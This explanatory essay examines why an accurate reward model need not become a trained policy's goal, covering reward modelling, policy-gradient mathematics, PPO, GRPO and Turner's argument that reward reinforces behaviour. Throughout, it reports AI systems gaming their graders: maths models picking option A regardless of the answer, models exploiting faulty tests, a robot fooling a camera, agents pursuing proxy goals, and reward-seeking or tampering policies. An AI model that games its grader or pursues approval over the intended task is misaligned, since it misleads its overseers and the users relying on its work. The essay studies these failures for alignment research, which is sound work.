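# Why an accurate reward model need not become the trained policy's goal

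## What a reward model, a policy and a policy's goal are

In reinforcement learning, developers score what an AI system does, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system can learn to pursue something other than what the scores measured, even if every score was right. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice maths questions and rewarded only correct answers, but always put the correct answer at option A. When they shuffled the options, many models kept choosing A. Llama 3.1-8B picked it 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right, compared with 82% without the biased training.

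The scores in that experiment came from a check against an answer key. Most of what people want from a language model, such as a helpful reply or a fair summary, has no answer key, so developers train a second system to do the scoring.

### From preferences to a policy

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the method as a split between learning what the user wants and learning how to achieve it. Developers usually start from a large model that has already learned to predict text. They have it write two outputs for the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. After many such comparisons they fit a reward model: a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for how well the output meets the preferences in the data. The standard loss, which appears for instance in the technical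 report on *Helios* (2025), a language model for the energy industry, is the average over all comparisons of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big).$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the output the person preferred, $y^{-}$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between their scores into a probability that the person prefers $y^{+}$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting the reward model raises the scores of preferred outputs relative to the others. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged.

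The policy is the system that produces the outputs and that users eventually interact with. During training, it writes outputs for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines this objective formally, with an optional penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. The expected score is an average over the training prompts and the outputs the policy itself writes for them, so the scores the reward model would give to other prompts or outputs don't affect the policy's training.

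### What "accurate" means

Researchers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output already known to be better. Shang and colleagues' definition also covers examples with several rejected outputs, where the preferred output must score higher than all of them. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) reports this stricter measure separately, as best-of-N accuracy, and it can be much lower than accuracy on pairs. If its errors were independent, a reward model that ranks each pair correctly 90% of the time would give the best of four outputs the highest score only about 73% of the time.

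A figure like this depends on both the reward model and the set of test pairs. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, argue that the fixed, pre-labelled datasets used in most evaluations have limited coverage and often fail to show how a reward model will do on new prompts. The figure also predicts poorly how training will go. Shang and colleagues built versions of the metric that weight each error by the harm it does in training, and even these sometimes correlated only weakly with the language model's performance after training.

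From here on, an "accurate reward model" is one that ranks outputs correctly by the intended goal, meaning whatever the designers want the policy to pursue. It must do so even out of distribution, on inputs unlike its training data. This is a much stronger condition than a good test result, and a generous assumption. Leike and colleagues wanted a reward model that is accurate even on states the agent has never visited, but they acknowledged that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution. The assumption is still useful because it rules out inaccurate scores as the cause if the policy goes wrong.

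Training can still go wrong when the reward model is accurate in the strong sense. The answer key in the maths experiment was accurate in this sense, since it would have scored the shuffled questions correctly too, but the biased training included no shuffled questions.

### What it means for a policy to have a goal

People use "a policy's goal" in two senses. In the behavioural sense, it is the goal that best explains and predicts what the policy does, including in new situations. In the internal sense, it is an objective that the network represents and that guides its choices.

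Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a standard illustration of the behavioural sense, a mouse in a maze. The mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its turns well. Similarly, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a trained model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if the model does the corresponding task well there without further tuning. They add that the model need not represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. By this test, one policy can be consistent with several goals at once. For example, "answer correctly" and "choose A" both fit a model that has only been given questions whose answer is A. Telling them apart requires a distinguishing situation, one in which the two goals call for different actions.

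Behavioural goals are useful mainly if policies act consistently outside training, as they do in at least one simple setting. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then gave each agent mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They fitted a score for each object to each agent's choices, modelling the probability of choosing one object over another as $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, as reward models do for human preferences. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although the training had not required the agents' preferences between unfamiliar pairs to be consistent.

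The internal sense of "goal" is stricter. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A policy might do well in training without doing this. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay that defines goals similarly, counts a policy with no learned goals as neither aligned nor misaligned.

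Evidence for goals in the internal sense has to come from inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a grid to a goal square and trained small classifiers (probes) on its internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's location, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is a toy task, and the prompt told the model where to go, so the result shows that a network can carry goal-relevant information, but not where in the network a goal learned from reward would be represented. Still, the paper gives good reasons for looking inside. A policy may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, whatever its goal, and a policy with an unwanted goal may behave well because good behaviour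 serves that goal for now.

The two senses can also support different conclusions about the same policy. Mishra and colleagues found that some of their models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found this in about 66% of test items, while a cruder check that only looked for the right number found it in about 19%. The model's selections suggest that it had largely learned to choose A. Its written reasoning suggests that it was trying to solve the problem, though that reasoning is only indirect evidence of its internal representations.

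Rajcic and Søgaard object to both senses. In a maze with no cheese, every path serves the goal of reaching cheese equally well, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. Behaviour also doesn't settle how specifically to describe a goal, for example as reaching this piece of cheese, reaching any cheese or ending hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. That may be right, but the question about reward models only requires comparing two candidate goals in a situation where they would lead to different behaviour. We can usually see whether a mouse heads for the cheese or for the corner where the cheese used to be, without settling exactly what it wants from the cheese.

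Below, "goal" therefore means the behavioural goal unless the text specifies the internal sense. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) take the same approach in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treating an AI's motivations as a model for predicting its decisions and making no claim about mechanisms. The drawback, according to *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions (often confuse AI alignment discussions)* (2023), is that a correct mechanistic definition predicts more about new cases, although behavioural definitions are far easier to check and remain usable when people are confused about the underlying mechanism. This drawback matters because the reason for asking about goals is to predict behaviour in new cases. The main point of a follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, is that policies that behave identically in training can behave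 very differently in deployment, depending on what drove the behaviour.

### Four failures, and the one that accuracy rules out

An agent in Shah and colleagues' paper failed in two ways that are easy to confuse. It had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to do so by following an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it became incompetent and got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view alone but replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed that partner competently from sphere to sphere and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. In this second case, the agent had kept its skills but was using them for a proxy goal, a goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. It also did worse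 than with its view flipped, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores around zero.

The table lists these alongside two failures that involve the grader, which is the reward model, program or person that assigns the scores.

| Failure | What the policy does | Example | Does an accurate reward model rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting wrong scores | Produces outputs that the grader overrates | Holds a claw between the camera and a ball, so that it seems to grasp the ball | Yes |
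| Incompetence in new settings | Stops doing anything effective | Gets stuck when its view is upside down | No |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues a proxy goal | Follows a misleading partner through the wrong spheres | No |
| Pursuit of the grader's approval | Acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards | Gives an even number because a note says the grader rewards even numbers, though the user asked for an odd one | No |

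People often call exploiting wrong scores "reward hacking". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses imperfect stand-ins for the intended goal under "goal misspecification" and separates this from goal misgeneralization, much as the table does.

An accurate reward model removes the first failure because it never scores a worse output above a better one. A small gap remains because a correct ranking fixes the order of the scores but not their size. Suppose three outputs are really worth 0, 9 and 10, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10. The order is right, but a policy that alternates between the worst and best outputs gets an average score of 5, while a policy that always gives the output worth 9 scores only 1. The problem disappears once the policy gives the top-scoring output for every prompt.

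Goal misgeneralization needs a tighter definition that excludes plain incompetence. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) consider a policy's trajectory $\tau$ in a new environment. The trajectory has probability $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ if it comes from an agent optimizing some reward function, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ if it comes from a device with no goal. The policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper never formally defines "low reward". Shah and colleagues also require that the policy still be capable of achieving the intended goal. The maths models that reached the right number and chose A anyway meet this condition fairly clearly. Where the reasoning also broke down, lost ability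 is a competing explanation.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* distinguishes exploitation from goal misgeneralization by the score the original reward function would give the bad behaviour in the new environment. A high score indicates exploitation, and a low score indicates misgeneralization. According to the essay, this distinction blurs when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it. Assuming an accurate reward model removes this ambiguity. Such a model ranks competent bad behaviour low in every environment, so that behaviour cannot count as exploitation.

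Reward-seeking, the pursuit of the grader's approval, is harder to classify. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for policies that represent the grader and act on their beliefs about it. A policy can score well without representing the grader. While an accurate grader is evaluating the policy and the policy's beliefs about it are correct, reward-seeking and the intended behaviour look the same. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a simple example. A system trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right, may learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the human engineer would say. Both strategies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineer.

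The table leaves out tampering, in which a policy interferes with the system that computes its reward. Leike and colleagues note that this may call for more secure software and hardware rather than a more accurate reward model. They also described a "reward-result gap", in which a policy seems to optimize something other than a correct reward function, and traced it largely to imperfect training, with sparse rewards, too little exploration or bad settings. The maths experiment shows that the gap can also arise without those causes. Choosing A every time earned full marks for correctness in training, so further training on the same questions would never have penalized it.

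### Four views of what the policy pursues

Researchers disagree about what a policy will pursue after training on accurate scores. Some think reward reinforces behaviour and does not set a goal, so training produces a collection of habits and drives tied to particular contexts. Others stress that many goals earn the same rewards in training, and that the biases of the network and the learning algorithm determine which one the policy learns. A more worrying prediction is that capable policies will come to aim at the grader's approval, because that strategy scores well in almost any training environment. Optimists think accurate rewards and broad training are enough in practice to produce the intended goal, because few proxy goals would still score well across sufficiently varied situations.

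## How a reward model's scores change a policy

Policy gradients are a family of algorithms that turn scores into changes in a policy's weights. The four views differ on what these algorithms produce. The mathematics requires little more than school calculus, and it is enough to work out much of what a reward model can pass on to a policy.

### Deriving the update

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. Its expected score on that prompt is each output's score times its probability, added up:

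$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The full objective averages this over the training prompts, so one prompt is enough to follow the argument. To raise $J$, the algorithm works out how $J$ changes with each weight and moves the weights a small step in the direction that increases it. The list of these derivatives is the gradient, $\nabla_\theta J$. The reward model stays fixed at this stage, so $r(x,y)$ is a constant and only the probabilities have derivatives:

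$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Nobody can add up this sum. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the LLaMa model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 of them, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, mention. That makes about 33 trillion possible outputs of just three tokens. The way round this is an identity about logarithms. The derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi$. Substituting this gives

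$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The sum is now an average over the policy's own outputs, so the algorithm can estimate it from a sample. It has the policy write some outputs, gets a score for each, multiplies each score by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and averages the results. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer algorithms for language models as a series of repairs to REINFORCE.

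One repair deals with noise. If all the scores are positive, every sampled output gets a push upwards, and a good output gains on a bad one only because its push is larger. Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ from every score fixes this, and it leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

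A good choice of baseline, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), is the policy's expected score on the prompt. The update for one sampled output is then

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The difference $r-b$ is the output's advantage. An output that scores above the baseline becomes more probable, one that scores below it becomes less probable, and the strength of the push is proportional to the gap. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, just as it changed nothing when developers fitted the reward model.

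Suppose a policy can write three summaries of an email: a poor one (probability 70%, score 0), a fair one (29%, score 1) and an excellent one (1%, score 3). Its expected score is 0.32, and subtracting this from each score gives advantages of −0.32, 0.68 and 2.68. Training reinforces the excellent summary far more strongly than the fair one each time the policy writes it, but the policy writes it only once in a hundred samples, so early in training the fair summary gets more reinforcement in total.

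The policy computes all its outputs with the same weights, so a training step that makes one output more probable also changes the probabilities of other outputs, including outputs for other prompts. How they change depends on the network. All generalization from training comes from this side effect.

### How PPO and GRPO vary it

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several steps on each batch of outputs. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the batch, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch was generated. PPO also clips this ratio. With a clip setting of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its probability is more than 20% above its old value. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes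 that PPO is roughly the same as the plain policy gradient inside the clipping range.

PPO also changes how each token is credited for the score. A reward model scores only the complete output, and REINFORCE applies that score equally to every token, including those that made the output worse. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from an unfinished output. Roughly, a token gets credit if the prediction rises after it. The critic is trained on the same scores, so it helps distribute them over the tokens but adds no other information from the reward model.

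Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one of four answers to a maths question is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

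### What reaches the policy

In all these algorithms, the reward model affects the update only through a multiplier on the gradient of the log-probability. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this multiplier the "gradient coefficient". In plain REINFORCE, it is $r(x,y)$.

Reinforcement learning updates the policy using the reward model's score for an output, but not the reward model's weights or its reasons for the score. A low score therefore has the same effect on the policy whether the reward model marked the output down for a wrong date or for rudeness. Because the reward model is a neural network, an algorithm could in principle differentiate through it to find which changes to an output would raise the score. But text consists of discrete tokens, which the policy picks by sampling, and derivatives don't pass through that step. *Direct Preference Optimization*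 (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the discreteness of text as the reason developers usually use reinforcement learning here.

Training uses the reward model to score only outputs that the policy writes, so how it would score any other output does not affect the policy, as Razin, Wang and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025).

In the maths experiment, the grader was an answer key, and the right answer was always option A. Suppose the researchers had replaced the key with a grader that gives a point for any A without checking the mathematics. Both graders would have given the same score to every output on every training question. With the same random choices, every update would also have been the same, and the two runs would have produced policies with identical weights, so no fact about the policy could depend on which grader was the accurate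 one.

Training on reward gives a policy little information. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines estimates that supervised learning provides bits in proportion to the number of tokens, while a policy gradient provides a roughly fixed number per output, regardless of length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million outputs, which at one bit each is less than a megabyte. The company's experiments fit the estimate. Llama-3.1-8B learned mathematics from reward as well when the company trained only a small add-on with about 3 million parameters as when it trained all 8 billion of the model's weights.

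Scores that carry few bits of information can still change behaviour a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, observes that reinforcement learning often brings strong gains in as few as ten steps. It attributes this to each bit being about success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task. The essay assumes a perfectly specified reward, as here. It argues that reinforcement learning works only on models that are already strong, because it can move them just a short distance, in a very precise direction. If that is right, most of the concepts a trained policy could build a goal from were in the model before the first score, and the scores selected among them.

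The reward model and the policy may well share knowledge, because developers often build the reward model from a copy of the language model they later train as the policy, as Rafailov and colleagues note. The policy may therefore have a concept of helpfulness much like the reward model's, but it did not get that concept from the scores. The alignment researcher Alex Turner starts from how scores update a policy when he argues that reward reinforces behaviour and does not set a goal.

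### Where the updates lead

The updates describe single steps. For the usual form of the objective there is also an exact description of the best possible endpoint. That form includes the penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. For one prompt, the policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

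The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. If the reward model is accurate everywhere, only the second reason applies.

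The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes one rearrangement, which Lambert writes out line by line. Putting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right].$$

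The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds the same exponential form in control theory work from 2005 and 2007, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

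In the email example, with the original policy as the reference and $\beta=1$, the best policy writes the poor summary 41% of the time, the fair one 47% and the excellent one 12%. With $\beta=0.25$, it writes the excellent summary 99% of the time. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring of the outputs that the reference policy could produce. At ordinary values of $\beta$, the best policy is a compromise between scoring well and staying close to the original policy, so even a flawless reward model and endless training leave some of the original policy's behavior in place.

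The formula guarantees the best distribution of outputs on the training prompts, by this objective, only if the policy can set the probability of every output to every prompt independently and trains until no improvement is left. Real networks meet neither condition. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that a given network may be unable to represent this best distribution. Training is also approximate. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that GRPO's usual way of adding the penalty gives biased gradients, so it does not optimize the intended objective. According to Lambert's textbook, many developers of reasoning models leave the penalty out altogether.

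The guarantee covers only the training prompts, even if a network meets it in full, and this limit matters more for the question of goals. A prompt outside training contributes no term to the objective, so every way of responding to it is equally optimal. The penalty doesn't help, because the algorithm computes it on the same training prompts. With an accurate reward model, $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ would describe good behaviour on every prompt, but the objective doesn't require the policy to match it outside training. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that users can type any text, which makes heavy demands on a policy's ability to generalize.

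The guarantee also covers only the probabilities of outputs, and many computations can produce the same probabilities. A network might match $\pi^*$ on the training prompts by memorizing answers, working out what would serve the user, or predicting what the grader would approve of.

Korbak and colleagues divide failures into choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. Goal misgeneralization fits neither description well, since a policy can match the right target on every training prompt and depart from it on other prompts. They treat a language model as a single distribution over texts, with no prompts, so their mathematics cannot represent this case.

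The formula does support one argument for a closer link between the two models. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward and get $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, so anyone who has the best policy and the reference policy can recover the reward model's scores, up to a constant for each prompt. In this sense, a language model is "secretly a reward model", as their subtitle puts it, and a perfectly trained policy contains the reward model's scores even for outputs it hardly ever writes. But the scores are recoverable only on prompts where the policy has reached the optimum, and calculating them from the policy's probabilities doesn't show that the network represents them or uses them to choose its outputs.

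### A policy with two rules

A small example shows how the training prompts, rather than the reward model, can determine which goal a policy learns. A policy plays levels of a game and scores 1 if it reaches a coin and 0 otherwise. The scoring is correct on every possible level. At the start of each level, the policy picks the rule "go to the coin" with probability $p$ and the rule "go right" otherwise. It has a single weight $\theta$, and $p=\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model's loss.

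On most levels the coin is at the far right, so both rules take the same path and score 1. On a share $a$ of the levels the coin is somewhere else, and only "go to the coin" reaches it. These are the distinguishing situations. The expected reward is

$$J=(1-a)\cdot 1+a\cdot p=1-a+ap.$$

The derivative of $\sigma(\theta)$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=a\,p\,(1-p).$$

Suppose the policy starts at $p=0.1$. If $a=0$, the gradient is 0 because the policy earns the maximum reward at any value of $p$. If $a=0.02$, the gradient is $0.02\times0.1\times0.9=0.0018$. The policy follows the wrong rule nine times out of ten, but it still earns 98.2% of the maximum reward.

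For small steps, $\theta$ changes at the rate $\eta\,a\,p(1-p)$. Multiplying by $p(1-p)$ again gives the rate at which $p$ changes, $\eta\,a\,p^2(1-p)^2$. The time to get from $p=0.1$ to $p=0.9$ is

$$T=\frac{1}{\eta\,a}\int_{0.1}^{0.9}\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2}\approx\frac{26.6}{\eta\,a}.$$

The integral doesn't involve $a$, so the time to learn the right rule grows as $1/a$. The table takes $\eta=1$.

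| Share of distinguishing levels, $a$ | Gradient at $p=0.1$ | Steps from $p=0.1$ to $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | about 27 |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | about 130 |
| 0.02 | 0.0018 | about 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 0.00009 | about 27,000 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

The formula for the optimal policy doesn't show how the speed of learning depends on $a$, the fraction of levels that are distinguishing. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy at $p=0.1$, the optimal policy goes to the coin on 99.96% of distinguishing levels for every $a$ above zero. Even one distinguishing level in a million makes the right rule optimal, but the policy may need millions of steps to learn it, and developers usually stop long before that if the score looks nearly perfect. GRPO speeds up learning, but its gradient is still proportional to $a$. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gradient $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$,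 which is 0.006 at $p=0.1$ and $a=0.02$, more than three times as large as without the division.

No improvement to the reward model would help here, because $a$ depends only on the levels. Razin and colleagues showed more generally that a policy learns slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if the policy's own outputs get nearly equal scores.

A real network may not contain two separate rules. It may have neither, or it may have many partial tendencies that respond to walls, enemies and the coin in different mixtures, with no single weight that sets the balance between them. The toy policy also learns nothing from levels where its rules agree, whereas a real network starts out unable to play and learns mostly on those levels. Each successful run there strengthens whichever features most easily make the successful moves more probable, and those features could track either the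 coin or the right-hand wall. The scores are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the network and the learning algorithm. Researchers therefore ran the experiment with real agents in CoinRun, the game behind this example.

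## The view that reward reinforces behaviour and does not set a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that even very capable agents trained by reinforcement learning will generally not be reward optimizers, because reward reinforces behaviour during training. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward anywhere in its network.

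His first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. Most of those thoughts were about things like seeing friends or the shop being nearby. Reward doesn't create thoughts about reward, but if the person had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, it would have strengthened that thought too, and after enough repetitions the person might care mainly about reward.

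Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot notice the rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it will know that pressing it would make it more inclined to press it again, but nothing in its training has made that outcome attractive. Early in training, the robot might think "putting this away will lead to reward". Turner replies that in a blue room it might equally think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue", and asks why anyone would single out either thought.

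### What an update strengthens

The first version of the essay claimed that policy gradients reinforce the computations that came before the reward. In November 2022 Turner corrected this as not true in general, and now describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A small calculation shows why the correction matters. Suppose the robot picks up the object in front of it with probability

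$$p=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i f_i\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of an internal feature, such as "rubbish ahead" or "this will earn reward", and $w_i$ is how strongly that feature pushes the robot towards picking things up. If the robot picks the object up and the action has advantage $A$, the policy gradient changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,A\,(1-p)\,f_i.$$

An inactive feature has $f_i=0$ and gains no influence, which supports Turner's claim that reward can't strengthen an absent thought. But an active feature gains influence even if its weight was zero and it played no part in the decision. Reward can therefore strengthen a thought about reward that was merely present when the action succeeded. The blue wall feature gains as much influence as the rubbish feature if both are equally active, and only episodes in other rooms or with other objects can make their weights differ.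 This is a simplification, because in a deep network the features change too.

Reward cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs, and experiments with faulty tests, which give wrong scores, fit this point. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit the tests unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects a different cause for the slow learning, that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of exploiting tests from one problem to the next.

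Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restates Turner's argument for readers who picture training as giving a dog biscuits. The scores only change the policy's weights, so the policy never receives anything. Ringer compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, and recommends thinking of reward as selection rather than incentive. A comment on the post cautions against thinking only about selection, since gradient descent adjusts one network step by step and the path can affect the result. Ringer also concludes that a learned goal obviously won't be "get more reward", because the model doesn't see the reward. This doesn't follow, because a policy can have goals about things it never observes directly, and a language model has read a great deal about how developers score language models.

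### Three claims

Turner returned to the essay in December 2025 and separated three claims in it. One is that the definition of reinforcement learning does not make reward the optimization target. Whether a trained policy pursues reward is a fact about that policy, so the claim that it does needs an argument beyond the name "reinforcement learning". This is hard to dispute, and the two-rule policy in the coin game is an example because it could earn full reward by going right.

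Turner also claims that reward functions, in realistic settings, don't represent goals. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas he sees reward as a schedule for strengthening behaviour. His description is clearly better when developers reward intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves, as they often do. It fits an accurate reward model less well, because such a model does rank outputs by the intended goal. Even then, the policy receives updates and not the ranking. Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and should ask what kind of thinking a training process builds. On this view, making a reward model more accurate helps only if it changes which behaviour training strengthens.

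The remaining claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal. It doesn't follow from the other two, since an agent could come to pursue reward even if nothing in the definition requires it. Turner offered several arguments for the prediction.

### Exploration

Some reinforcement learning algorithms come with proofs that they reach the best possible policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much future reward is available from each state $s$, and repeatedly replaces it with

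$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. A large reward anywhere raises the estimates of neighbouring states, then of their neighbours, until the agent heads for it from far away. If people learned like this, Turner observes, a rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there to take it.

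The proofs assume that the algorithm covers every state and action. An agent in the real world that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. Language models don't meet the assumption either, since they train on only a tiny fraction of the outputs they could write. Turner adds that a capable agent may avoid some experiences because it foresees that they would change what it cares about, just as people avoid addictive drugs.

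If reward only reinforces behaviour, policies aren't guaranteed to pursue reward, but they may still do so. Critics also replied that limited exploration favours the task over the reward only if the two agree in practice. If a human rater is slightly too easy to flatter, for example, a policy that aims at the rating will keep earning more reward than one that aims at the task. An accurate reward model never overrates flattery, so with such a model this objection applies only when the policy can interfere with the scoring itself.

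### Evolution

The most common argument for expecting trained agents to optimize reward is that training selects them for high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on, but humans don't pursue that. Fitness is about as accurate a score as there could be, because it counts exactly what evolution favours. This one counterexample shows that "selected for X" doesn't imply "pursues X", but it is weak evidence of how often the inference fails.

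Critics have challenged the example on several grounds. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* focuses on results and argues that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's own measure. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* focuses on motives. Suppose someone offered to kill you now and use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximizer would welcome the offer, but most people would find it abhorrent. Both essays can be right, but only motives bear on Turner's claim, and the offer is a good test of whether people are motivated to maximize fitness.

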